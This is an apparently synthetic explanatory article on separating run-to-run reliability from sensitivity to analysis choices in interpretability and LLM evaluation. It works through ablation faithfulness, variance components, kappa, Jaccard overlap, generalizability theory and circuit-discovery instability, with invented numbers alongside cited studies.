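# Repeatability and Sensitivity to Analysis Choices in Interpretability and Model Evaluation

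## What is the difference between repeating a measurement and varying the analysis?

A measurement is repeatable if doing it again in the same way gives nearly the same answer. It is sensitive to analysis choices if the answer changes when the analyst, still asking the same question, does some step in a different way that a competent colleague would also accept.

Both properties matter in two branches of AI research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Model evaluation measures what a network can do, or tends to do, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the answers. In a related practice, researchers use language models to label texts for other studies. The results in each case depend on choices of data, method and settings, and researchers often report a single number from one set of choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard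 (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, object that interpretability researchers frequently publish explanations without an estimate of uncertainty. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, find a similar gap in labelling, where researchers usually check only one combination of model and task design against human labels.

From here on, a *configuration* is one full set of choices: data source, method, settings, metric and decision rule. A *run* is one execution of a configuration. *Reliability* is agreement between repeated runs of the same configuration. *Analytic stability* is agreement between results when the analyst varies defensible choices to answer the same question. A choice is *defensible* if a competent analyst could justify it in advance for that question.

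### Circuits, ablations and features

A language model consists of many components that pass numbers, called activations, to one another. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. They test this claim by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activations with other values and seeing how the output changes. The replacements may be zeros, the component's average activations over many inputs, or its activations on a different input.

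An experimenter can ablate the circuit, to see whether the behaviour needs it, or ablate everything else, to see whether the circuit is enough. *Faithfulness*, as the word is used here, comes from ablating everything else. It is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, call this quantity sufficiency and compute it as a ratio:

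faithfulness = (mean score with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (mean score of the intact model)

A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Méloux and colleagues prefer circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model neuron by neuron. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active *features* out of many. One feature might be active mainly on passages about contracts, another on French verbs. There are usually too many features for people to label, so a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. An *autointerpretability score* measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active on other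 passages. The score therefore depends on the autoencoder, the model that wrote the description, the passages, and the predictor, which is commonly another language model.

### One circuit and two ablations

Suppose a researcher studies a small language model that reads prompts such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" and continues with "Anna". She measures the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The intact model's average margin over 1,000 prompts is 4.0. She has identified a circuit of twenty components. When she holds every other component at its average activity, the margin is 3.44, so the circuit's faithfulness is 3.44/4.0 = 0.86.

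She runs the measurement ten times, drawing 1,000 new prompts from the same template each time. The scores lie between 0.85 and 0.87. Then she sets the outside components to zero instead of to their average, changes nothing else, and does ten more runs. These scores lie between 0.40 and 0.42.

Reliability is high under each ablation, but analytic stability across the two is poor. More runs with average ablation would have made the 0.86 more precise, but they would not have revealed the problem because they would all have used the same ablation method.

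Replacing a component's activity with its average preserves whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a person's name should come next. Replacing it with zeros removes that information too, and may put later components into a state that never occurs in normal use. So the drop in score could mean that the circuit lacks parts it needs, or that the zeros broke something unrelated to the behaviour. Deciding between these explanations requires an argument about what the researcher wanted to know.

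Real results can show the same pattern. Méloux and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for the circuit behind a task in which the model must produce a later year than the one in the prompt. The circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs when the replacement value was one kind of average, and on 41% when it was an average specific to the position in the text. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, the error was 73% with either average. This comparison is less clean than the invented one, because the search also returned a different circuit under each setting, but it suggests that one cannot tell in advance which results an ablation choice will change.

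### The four combinations

A measurement can have either property without the other, so there are four possible cases. The numbers below continue the example and are also invented.

| | Ten runs, average ablation | Ten runs, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Both properties hold | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Only reliability holds | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Only analytic stability holds | 0.52 to 0.98, mean 0.76 | 0.50 to 0.97, mean 0.75 |
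| Neither holds | 0.55 to 0.96, mean 0.77 | 0.12 to 0.68, mean 0.39 |

If both hold, a reader may treat the score as a fact about the circuit and the model, but only within the range of what the researcher tried, because a third ablation could still give 0.50.

If only reliability holds, the reader may believe the score of 0.86 under average ablation, but should not assume it holds under other kinds of ablation. Reiter and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when seven language models labelled tweets as offensive or hateful. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of one task design, and 0.76 between different task designs for the same model and tweets.

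In the case where only analytic stability holds, a single run is of little use, but the average over many runs may be good, and the two ablations agree only in their averages. Someone who ran each ablation once might get 0.95 and 0.55 and conclude that the choice of ablation matters a great deal. Noise can also hide a real difference. With runs this scattered, ten per ablation could easily miss a true gap of 0.1. *Criterion M1 — Reliability*, a page from an online framework for judging claims about mechanisms, calls this case high *apparent* consistency and attributes it to noise that averages out.

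If a score varies both between runs and between ablations, the reader learns little from it, and can't tell how much each source contributes unless the researcher did several runs under each ablation. In the bottom row of the table, the two averages differ by much more than the scatter between runs would explain, so both noise and the choice of ablation affect the score. It is therefore practical to examine reliability first, because judging a difference between analyses requires knowing how much the score varies between runs.

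More runs or more prompts will usually make a noisy average more reliable, though they take more computing time. They don't help when a result depends on the choice of ablation. In that case, the researcher has to argue that one ablation fits the question better or report both numbers.

### What changes from one run to the next

The researcher in the example drew new prompts for every run, but she could also have reported "ten repeated runs" if she had used the same prompts each time. "Repeated runs" can refer to at least five procedures, which test different things.

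An *exact rerun* repeats a measurement without redrawing anything. If the program involves no chance, perfect agreement shows little more than that it does the same thing twice, including any bugs. With commercial language models, however, identical inputs can produce different outputs. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), attributes this to randomness in the underlying software and hardware and to providers modifying their models.

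A run with a *new random seed* keeps the data the same but changes the random parts of the procedure. The three runs by Reiter and colleagues are roughly this kind of repeat. The tweets and prompts stayed the same, and the models ran at temperature 1, where a model picks its words partly at random.

A run on a *new sample of prompts* tests whether the result would survive a different draw from the same source. What it shows depends on which steps are repeated. The invented researcher kept her circuit and scored it again. Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing with replacement from the original one (the bootstrap) and repeated the whole circuit search on each. A fixed circuit could have a very steady score even if the search that found it returns a different circuit every time. *Criterion M1 — Reliability* requires 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the prompts. Any two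 subsamples drawn without replacement share on average four fifths of their prompts, so their results will agree more closely than those from two fresh samples would.

Retraining an autoencoder on the same language model produces a new set of features. Feature 4,127 in the old set does not correspond to feature 4,127 in the new one, so the researcher must match features before comparing the sets, for example by pairing those that point in similar directions. The result of the comparison depends partly on the matching rule.

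A *retrained model* is a new object of measurement. Two networks trained on the same data from different starting values may solve a task differently, in which case a disagreement between their circuits is a correct finding. The disagreement counts against a claim about networks of this kind, but not against a claim about the one network studied. The same holds for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Criterion M1 — Reliability* includes agreement across checkpoints in its definition of reliability, because a result found at only one checkpoint may be an artefact of that stage of training. That worry is reasonable, but a network halfway through training is a different object from the finished one.

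A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. Programs use that sequence for different purposes. In one script the parameter `seed` shuffles the prompts, in another it chooses which prompts to include, and in a third it sets the starting values of an autoencoder or of the language model itself. One seed sometimes controls several of these steps, so the spread across seeds mixes several levels of repetition. Definitions in the literature also cover more than one use. Barez and colleagues define agreement across seeds for researchers who "train or apply" a method several times, which can mean training a new autoencoder or running the same one again. *Criterion M1 — Reliability* groups random starting values, bootstrap sampling and the shuffling of prompts under seed reliability. The claim that "results are stable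 across five seeds" is therefore incomplete unless the paper also states what the seed changed and what stayed fixed.

The same step can involve both a random seed and an analysis choice. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise. Rerunning the experiment with a new seed draws different noise and repeats the measurement, but the analyst chooses how strong the noise is, so changing the strength varies the analysis.

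### Competing vocabularies

Several fields have words for this distinction, and the words do not line up.

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's international vocabulary, in which *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with replicate measurements over a short time. A note adds that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions, which generalizes the point about seeds. For reproducibility, JCGM requires different locations, operators and measuring systems, and allows different procedures. It also asks for a statement of what changed and what did not. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes intermediate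 precision, which falls between the two. The procedure and location stay the same over a long period, while calibrations, operators and measuring systems may change.

Repeatability in this sense is a strict form of reliability. Reproducibility differs from analytic stability. A second laboratory tests reproducibility when it follows the first laboratory's procedure exactly on its own equipment, without changing any analysis choices.

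The AAPOR task force uses four criteria for judging generative AI in survey research. Validity is whether the tool targets the intended task, and performance is how well it does the task. Reliability is consistency under the same conditions. Rothschild and colleagues apply it only to estimates, effects and conclusions, since the exact wording of a model's output may vary harmlessly. Sensitivity concerns "reasonable changes in inputs, procedures, or model choice". Reiter and colleagues restate sensitivity as stability across defensible task designs, which is narrower and closer to analytic stability. The original list of changes also includes the population or context in which the tool is used. An estimate for a different population answers a different question, so it should not be expected to agree with the first.

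Méloux and colleagues call the two properties variance and robustness. Variance is how much the results change when they resample the data, so it corresponds to reliability with new prompts. Robustness concerns the method's settings and the counterfactual, the altered input that supplies the replacement activity in an ablation. In their introduction, however, they list the choice of that input among the data-related factors, which shows that some choices are hard to assign to either category.

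The framework that contains *Criterion M1* separates reliability from consistency. Reliability covers prompt splits, seeds and checkpoints. *Criteria — Layer C* defines consistency as a finding that holds across prompt samples, ablation methods and seeds. Both lists include prompts and seeds, and only the ablation method is clearly an analysis choice. A result that changes with the seed would fail both criteria, so failing the consistency criterion does not by itself show whether a result is hard to repeat or sensitive to the analysis.

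Other authors use the word *stability* for both. In their 2020 work on veridical data science, which Méloux and colleagues cite with approval, Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier use it to mean that a conclusion survives reasonable changes to both the data and the model or algorithm. Barez and colleagues apply the term to random seeds, small changes of settings and paraphrases of the input. They propose a separate metric for each, so no information is lost if an author reports all of them. The term is misleading when authors check only seeds and claim stability.

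Another disadvantage of "sensitivity" and "stability" is that both already have meanings in metrology. The International Organization for Standardization's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition, lists them among the properties of measuring devices. Sensitivity in this sense is desirable, as in a sensitive pair of scales. For these reasons, the text below uses "analytic stability" instead of "stability" alone, and any claim of reliability comes with a statement of what the researcher redrew.

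### Neither property is validity

A measurement is valid if it captures what the researcher takes it to capture. Reliability and analytic stability do not establish this, because an instrument can be wrong in the same way every time and under every setting. For example, a bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms gives consistent but wrong readings. Metrology covers part of validity with the term trueness, which JCGM's *2.14 measurement trueness* defines as the closeness between the average of infinitely many repeated measurements and a reference value. Trueness concerns systematic error, not random error. The problem is worse in interpretability, where there is usually no reference value because nobody has an independent record of the true circuit.

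*The Five Validity Types* places reliability under measurement validity and consistency under internal validity, which makes both parts of validity. They can still be distinguished from validity as a whole, since neither is enough to establish it. Rothschild and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for all uses of generative AI, because without it a good score may reflect success at a different task that is only superficially similar. They add that high sensitivity to small changes can be a sign that the task itself is not valid. Low sensitivity is weaker evidence that the task is valid.

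The claim that the invented circuit works out who receives the drink could be false even if its scores were those in the top row of the table, high and steady under both ablations. In every prompt from the researcher's template, the person who receives the drink is named first, so a circuit that merely copies the first name would match the full model on all of them. Drawing new samples or changing the ablation wouldn't reveal the error, because the prompts would still come from the same template. A few prompts that begin "Tom and Anna", with the recipient named second, would expose it.

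## How can the two kinds of variation be measured separately?

The researcher with the twenty-component circuit could easily see that her choice of ablation mattered, because the scores near 0.86 did not overlap with those near 0.41. If the results were closer or noisier, she could use a simple statistical model to estimate how much of the spread came from the ablation and how much from random variation between runs.

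### A model with two sources of variation

The model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + effect of the choice + run noise

or, in symbols, y_cr = μ + a_c + e_cr, where c is the choice (here an ablation method) and r is the run. The effect a_c is the distance between the long-run average under choice c and the overall mean μ. The noise e_cr is whatever remains in a single run. Runs are *nested* inside choices. Each run belongs to one choice only, and the third run under zero ablation has no special connection with the third run under average ablation. The model also assumes that choice effects and run noise are independent and that the noise is equally large under every choice.

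Now suppose she averages over C choices with R runs of each. The average contains the sum of C choice effects divided by C, and the sum of C × R noise terms divided by C × R. The variances of independent terms add up, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The choice effects therefore contribute C × (choice variance)/C², and the noise contributes CR × (run variance)/(CR)². This simplifies to:

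variance of the average = (choice variance)/C + (run variance)/(CR)

The number of runs, R, divides only the run variance. An analyst who uses a single ablation has C = 1, so her variance is (choice variance) + (run variance)/R. Adding runs can make the second term as small as she likes, but it doesn't reduce the choice variance.

The table gives the square root of this variance for two invented cases. In one, results vary a lot across analysis choices and hardly at all across runs, and in the other, the two amounts of variation are swapped.

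| | Choice SD 0.10, run SD 0.02 | Choice SD 0.02, run SD 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 choice, 1 run | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 1 choice, 25 runs | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 1 choice, 100 runs | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 5 choices, 5 runs each | 0.045 | 0.022 |

A single run has the same total uncertainty, 0.102, in both cases, so one result cannot distinguish them. When the variation comes mostly from analysis choices, 100 runs of one configuration give a standard error of 0.02/√100 = 0.002. Most papers would report this figure, and it is correct for that configuration, but the uncertainty that includes the choice of configuration is still 0.100. When run noise dominates, 25 runs reduce the total uncertainty from 0.102 to 0.028, so repeating runs is worthwhile.

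Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated confidence intervals that omit the variation due to analysis choices, using the example of a language model judge that scores other models' outputs. As the number of test items grew, the intervals narrowed around the value produced by one particular prompt and judge, and they contained the true value less often.

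The labelling experiment by Reiter and colleagues shows how large these parts can be in practice. They fitted a fuller version of the model to 252 estimates of the share of offensive tweets, one for each combination of seven language models, twelve task designs and three runs. Sampling tweets alone gave a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Run noise widened it to 1.6, task design to 11.1, and the choice of language model to 12.8. A team that only repeated one setup would have seen the increase from 1.5 to 1.6 and concluded that its measurements were very precise.

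### Estimating the two variances

The spread of runs within each choice gives the run variance. The spread of the averages between choices slightly overstates the choice variance, because each average still contains some noise from the runs. The analyst therefore has to subtract (run variance)/R, where R is the number of runs per choice.

Suppose the researcher adds a third ablation, which replaces outside activity with activity from a different input, and runs each method twice. Average ablation gives 0.85 and 0.87, zero ablation 0.40 and 0.42, and the new method 0.70 and 0.74. The variances within the pairs are 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0008. Their mean is 0.0004, so the run standard deviation is 0.02. The three averages, 0.86, 0.41 and 0.72, have a variance of 0.0530. Subtracting 0.0004/2 leaves 0.0528, which gives a choice standard deviation of about 0.23. If the choice of ablation had little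 effect, the subtraction could produce a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero.

The estimate of 0.23 is very imprecise because three choices leave only two degrees of freedom, however many runs there are. When run noise is small and the effects of the choices are normally distributed, the relative standard error of an estimated choice variance is about √(2/(C − 1)), which is 100% for three choices and still 47% for ten. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests this on a simulated judge whose scores depended on how its instructions were phrased. In 200 simulated studies with three phrasings each, the estimated phrasing variance was right on average, at 0.177, but its standard deviation across studies was 0.183.

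Zhu's simulated judge always returned the same scores for the same phrasing, so a repeat test would have missed the variance due to phrasing. A real judge also gave each of 20 responses the same score in both rounds of a small pilot.

Real decompositions can be just as imprecise. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate classroom lessons and measured how far the ratings departed from pupils' learning gains. By their median estimate, prompting strategy accounted for 2% of the variation in error, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. That interval is too wide to establish that prompts do not matter.

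### Agreement between scores

Variances are in the squared units of the score, so authors often prefer a single number between 0 and 1. For numerical scores the usual one is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of total variance that comes from lasting differences between the things measured:

ICC = (variance between things) / (variance between things + variance within things)

Suppose three circuits are each run twice and score 0.60 and 0.64, 0.74 and 0.70, and 0.80 and 0.84. The variance within each pair is 0.0008. The pair averages are 0.62, 0.72 and 0.82, with a variance of 0.0100. Averaging two runs halves the within-pair variance, so 0.0004 of this is noise, and the variance between circuits is 0.0096. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of total variance due to differences between circuits, is 0.0096/(0.0096 + 0.0008) = 0.92.

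Suppose three other circuits are more alike but are measured with the same noise: 0.68 and 0.72, 0.74 and 0.70, 0.72 and 0.76. Their averages have a variance of only 0.0004, all of which is explained by the noise left after averaging, so the ICC is 0. The instrument is as precise as before, but the ICC fell because the circuits differ too little to be distinguished by these runs.

Zhu demonstrates this with KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank a set of responses. With the simulated judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 was 0.01 when the responses were of equal quality and 0.68 when they varied widely. On a set of real verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, it was 0.5223, and on error-free verdicts it was 0.5231, so the value of 0.52 reflected the test set rather than the judge's reliability. Zhu recommends reporting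 the spread of the set alongside the coefficient, and also computing the coefficient on error-free labels where they exist.

An ICC also depends on what the experimenter held fixed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) measured how stable autointerpretability scores are for features of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For one type of score, the ICC was 0.82 when the descriptions of the features were paraphrased, and 0.18 when new example passages were drawn for writing the descriptions. The 0.82 does not show that the features have stable scores of their own, because each feature kept its original passages in the paraphrase experiment. A feature whose passages happened to raise its score kept that advantage under every paraphrase, and the ICC counted the advantage as a lasting difference between features. Drawing new passages revealed how much the scores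 depended on them.

### Agreement between labels

When the results are labels, variation between runs can be measured by the share of items on which two runs agree, or by the share whose labels flip. However, agreement can rise with accuracy even when the runs are independent. Suppose a model passes each item of a test with the same probability p, independently in each run. Two runs then agree on an item with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree on 90.5% of items if the model passes 95% of the time, and on 52% if it passes 60% of the time. The more accurate model looks far more consistent, although chance alone determines which items either model passes.

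Kappa statistics remove this effect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For both of these models, kappa is 0. *Cohen's kappa* compares two sets of labels and computes chance agreement from how often each set uses each label. Suppose two task designs label 100 tweets. They agree that 20 are offensive and 60 are not, and they disagree on the other 20, with each design calling ten of those offensive. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each design calls 30% of the tweets offensive, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

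*Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two sets of labels and pools them to compute chance agreement, which suits interchangeable runs. Suppose three runs label four tweets as offensive or not, and the tweets get 3, 0, 2 and 0 "offensive" votes. All pairs of runs agree on the first, second and fourth tweets, and one pair in three agrees on the third, so observed agreement is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 0.83. Five of the twelve votes are "offensive", so chance agreement is 0.51 and kappa is 0.66.

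Reiter and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa and agreement between task designs with Cohen's kappa. Before comparing designs, they combined each design's three runs by taking the most common label for each tweet. This removes much of the run noise from the comparison, so noise is unlikely to explain why median kappa fell from 0.91 between runs to 0.76 between designs.

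Kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if two designs agree on almost every item. If each design calls 2 of 100 tweets offensive and they have one of those in common, they agree on 98% of the tweets, but kappa is only 0.49 because chance agreement is 96.1%. As with the ICC, a low value may mean that the items vary little.

### Agreement between sets

Circuits and lists of top-scoring features are sets, so they can be compared by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten features with five in common have an overlap of 5/15 = 0.33, even though half of each list is shared.

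The level that chance alone would produce depends on size. Two random sets of k items from a pool of N share k²/N items on average, and together they contain about 2k − k²/N. Dividing one by the other gives a chance level of

k / (2N − k)

If two circuits of 10 components are chosen at random from a model with 100, their expected overlap (shared components divided by the components in either circuit) is about 10/190 = 0.05. For circuits of 80 components, it is about 80/120 = 0.67, a value that would suggest strong agreement between the smaller circuits. Unequal sizes also limit the overlap. If a circuit of 20 components lies entirely inside one of 40, their overlap is only 0.5, although the two results don't contradict each other.

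van der Ben and colleagues correct for chance by dividing the observed overlap by the chance level. They call the ratio *lift*. With about 250 features to choose from, two top-ten lists have a chance level of 10/490 = 0.02, and an overlap of 0.33 is a lift of about 16. They recommend caution when lift is below 2. For short lists this is a low bar, since a single shared feature out of ten gives an overlap of 1/19 and a lift of 2.6. Averaging over many pairs of lists makes such accidents matter less, but a study with two conditions has only one pair. Lift also has a ceiling that varies with the size of the list. For identical lists drawn from 250 features it is 49 if the lists have ten features and 9 if they have fifty, so it is risky to compare lifts across list lengths.

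### Generalizability theory

The model with choices and runs is a simple case of *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests. Generalizability theory splits the error in a score by source, whereas classical test theory treats the score as a true value plus a single error. Robert Brennan later wrote one of the standard textbooks on generalizability theory.

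Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain it with a clinical examination. A student meets one examiner, one actor playing a patient, and one medical case, each drawn from many possible ones. Each of these sources of error is a *facet*, and the student is the *object of measurement*. A large variance for examiners means they marked inconsistently. In the circuit example, the circuits are the objects of measurement, and the ablation method and the sample of prompts are facets.

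A design is *crossed* if every student answers the same questions, and *nested* if each student gets different ones. The researcher drew new prompts for every run, so her prompt samples were nested within ablations. She could have crossed the two by scoring both ablations on the same ten samples. A sample with unusually hard prompts would then tend to lower both scores, so much of its effect would cancel out of the difference between them, and she would measure the ablation's effect more precisely. Crossing also makes it possible to estimate *interactions*. Reiter and colleagues found one in their crossed experiment, where presenting tweets in batches of six raised the estimated share of hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

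How much error a facet causes depends on whether the reader wants to rank the objects or know their scores. Tavakol and Brennan distinguish *relative error*, which matters for ranking, from *absolute error*, which matters for the scores themselves. If zero ablation lowers every circuit's score by 0.45, the ranking of the circuits does not change, but a claim that a circuit is at least 80% faithful may fail. Relative error therefore includes only the interactions between the objects and the facets, while absolute error also includes the variances of the facets themselves.

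Suppose the variance between circuits is 0.010, the variance between ablations is 0.050, and the variance from their interaction and noise is 0.002. For scores from a single ablation, the *generalizability coefficient*, which uses relative error, is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.002) = 0.83. The *phi coefficient*, which uses absolute error, is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.050 + 0.002) = 0.16. These scores are therefore good enough to rank the circuits, but almost useless for estimating how faithful any one circuit is.

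Analysts also have to choose the object of measurement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on benchmarks scored by language-model judges, treats the AI system as the object. It criticises earlier work, including Messing's, for treating the test item as the object, which addresses the quality of the labels rather than the benchmark. With systems as objects, the important interaction is between systems and judges, because some judges favour particular systems. Averaging over more judges reduces the error from this interaction, but adding test items does not, for the same reason that extra runs could not reduce the choice variance.

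Once a pilot study has estimated the variances, the analyst can use the formula to predict the error of designs with other numbers of choices, items and runs. These predictions help her decide how to divide a compute budget.

### A list of choices is not a random sample

The formulas assume that the choices are a random sample from a population and that the choice variance is a property of that population. This is plausible for prompts, since a template or corpus can supply more of the same kind. It is much less plausible for ablation methods, because an analyst lists the three or four that she can think of or that her software offers.

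In generalizability theory, *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains, a facet is *random* if the researcher could exchange its conditions for any other set of the same size, and *fixed* if the study includes every condition to which the researcher wants to generalize. *Measuring medical students’ professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* adds that when the conditions of a fixed facet are not exchangeable, each needs a separate study. By this standard, the researcher should report average ablation and zero ablation side by side rather than pool them.

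The objection matters in practice because the result depends on what is on the list. With average ablation at 0.86 and zero ablation at 0.41, the estimated choice standard deviation is 0.32. If she adds two slight variants of average ablation, which give 0.85 and 0.87, it falls to 0.23. The circuit looks less sensitive, although it has not changed and she has learned almost nothing new. Pooling can also produce a meaningless number. The average of 0.86 and 0.41 is 0.635, which is not the circuit's faithfulness under either ablation.

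Researchers disagree about which choices count as a sample. Reiter and colleagues treat their seven language models as a sample from the models that people use for labelling. Messing treats prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because analysts select judges on purpose and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. His position seems easier to defend. The seven models come from only three families, and models from one developer may well behave similarly, so they carry less information than seven independent draws would. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their text collections and description-writing models as fixed, but they report ICC(2,1), which in the usual numbering is the version for randomly sampled conditions. The formula gives the same value whether conditions are fixed or random, but only random sampling would justify extending the result to conditions that they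 did not test.

A choice variance computed from a list of options still correctly describes that list. Two results as far apart as 0.86 and 0.41 are enough to refute the claim that the choice does not matter, and this requires no theory of sampling. A small variance is weaker evidence for that claim, because it covers only the listed options and an analyst can keep it small by listing near-duplicates.

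The list therefore needs its own justification. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* describes admissible observations as those a decision maker would accept in place of the one they have, which is close to the idea of a defensible choice. Tavakol and Brennan say that no rule determines which facets belong in a study and that investigators must defend their selection.

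For fixed choices, Messing recommends reporting how sensitive the result is to them next to the estimate. He notes that his intervals, which allow for new judges, are too wide when the reader cares only about the judges used. In his simulations, such intervals contained the true value 99 to 100% of the time rather than the intended 95%. The researcher can avoid this problem by treating her prompts as a sample and her ablations as a fixed list, with a separate standard error for each ablation.

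## Why do discovered circuits change with the data and with the settings?

The researcher in the running example already had a circuit and only needed to measure its faithfulness. Researchers who still need to find one often use automated methods, which score every connection in the model and keep those with the highest scores. Four steps can introduce variation: measuring the effect of one connection on one input, approximating that effect to save compute, averaging over a dataset, and deciding which connections to keep.

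### From one connection to a circuit

A connection, or *edge*, carries the output of one component into a later one. To measure its effect, the experimenter needs a pair of prompts. The *clean* prompt produces the behaviour, and the *corrupted* prompt changes a detail that the behaviour depends on. In the example with Anna, Tom and the drink, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "Tom" with "Peter", so that "Anna" is no longer the only sensible answer. She then runs the model on the clean prompt but makes one edge carry the activity it would have on the corrupted prompt:

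effect of the edge = (score with the edge's activity replaced) − (score of the intact model)

or, in symbols, E_e(x) = M(x; a_e ← a_e(x′)) − M(x). Here x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one, a_e the activity on edge e, and M the score for the task, such as the margin between the right name and the wrong one. If the margin falls from 4.0 to 3.2, the effect is −0.8.

The exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every edge and every prompt. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) replaces it with an estimate based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if the edge's activity changed slightly:

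EAP score = (a_e(x′) − a_e(x)) × ∂M/∂a_e

EAP takes the gradient at the clean prompt. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of how many different circuits can explain the same behaviour. However, it assumes the score changes linearly with the activity. If the activity falls by 0.5 and the gradient at the clean prompt is 1.0, the estimate is −0.5, even if the exact effect is −0.8 because the slope gets steeper away from the clean prompt.

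The version with integrated gradients, *EAP-IG*, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. One variant takes these points between the embeddings of the two inputs, and another takes them between the activations. A simpler variant, Clean-corrupted, uses only the two end points.

The method scores the edges on each prompt, combines the scores over the dataset, and uses the combined scores to select edges. Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes the basic procedure, in which the analyst sorts the edges by score and keeps the top k. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and add more, up to 2,000, until the selection contains a path from the model's input to its output. They drop dead-end edges, so the final circuit may have far fewer than 30 edges.

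### A near tie at the threshold

Selection turns small differences in scores into differences between circuits. Suppose a model has three edges, and the analyst keeps every edge whose average effect is at least 0.100 in absolute value. She runs the method on three invented datasets:

| | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.300 | 0.101 | 0.099 | A and B |
| Dataset 2 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.101 | A and C |
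| Dataset 3 | 0.300 | 0.101 | 0.100 | A, B and C |

No score differs by more than 0.002 between datasets, but the first two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of only 1/3. Keeping the top two edges would have led to the same swap. In a real model, dropping one edge can also disconnect several others from the output if it was their only link to it.

How often this happens depends partly on how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model where computing exact effects is feasible, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across prompts divided by the mean). The coefficient was often near 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for EAP scores.

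With a coefficient of variation of 1, the standard deviation equals the mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.1/√100 = 0.01 over 100 prompts. That is five times the 0.002 gap between edges B and C in the first dataset. If the true gap is also 0.002 and the errors are independent, C will rank above B in about 44% of datasets of this size. Reducing this to 5% would take about 13,500 prompts per dataset, or about 3,400 if the coefficient were 0.5.

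Variation between prompts does not make a circuit unstable unless the error that remains after averaging is larger than the gaps between the scores of edges near the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues describe the signal-to-noise ratio as often below 1, but this is for single prompts, and averaging over 100 of them multiplies the ratio by ten.

Their claim that EAP adds noise to the exact effects also needs qualifying, because the loss of signal is at least as much of a problem. On the name task, EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger proportion, so the coefficient of variation rose. This does make edges harder to rank, since shrinking all scores by the same factor would have left the coefficient unchanged.

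### Resampled prompts, new prompts and new wordings

To see how much the final circuits change, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the naming task from the running example (*indirect object identification*, or IOI), the later-year task (*Greater-Than*) and the verb-matching task (*subject-verb agreement*).

They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task, and compared the circuits in pairs. They also tested two other conditions, one with newly generated datasets of the same kind and one with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap. They report no figures for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, and they did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

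| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
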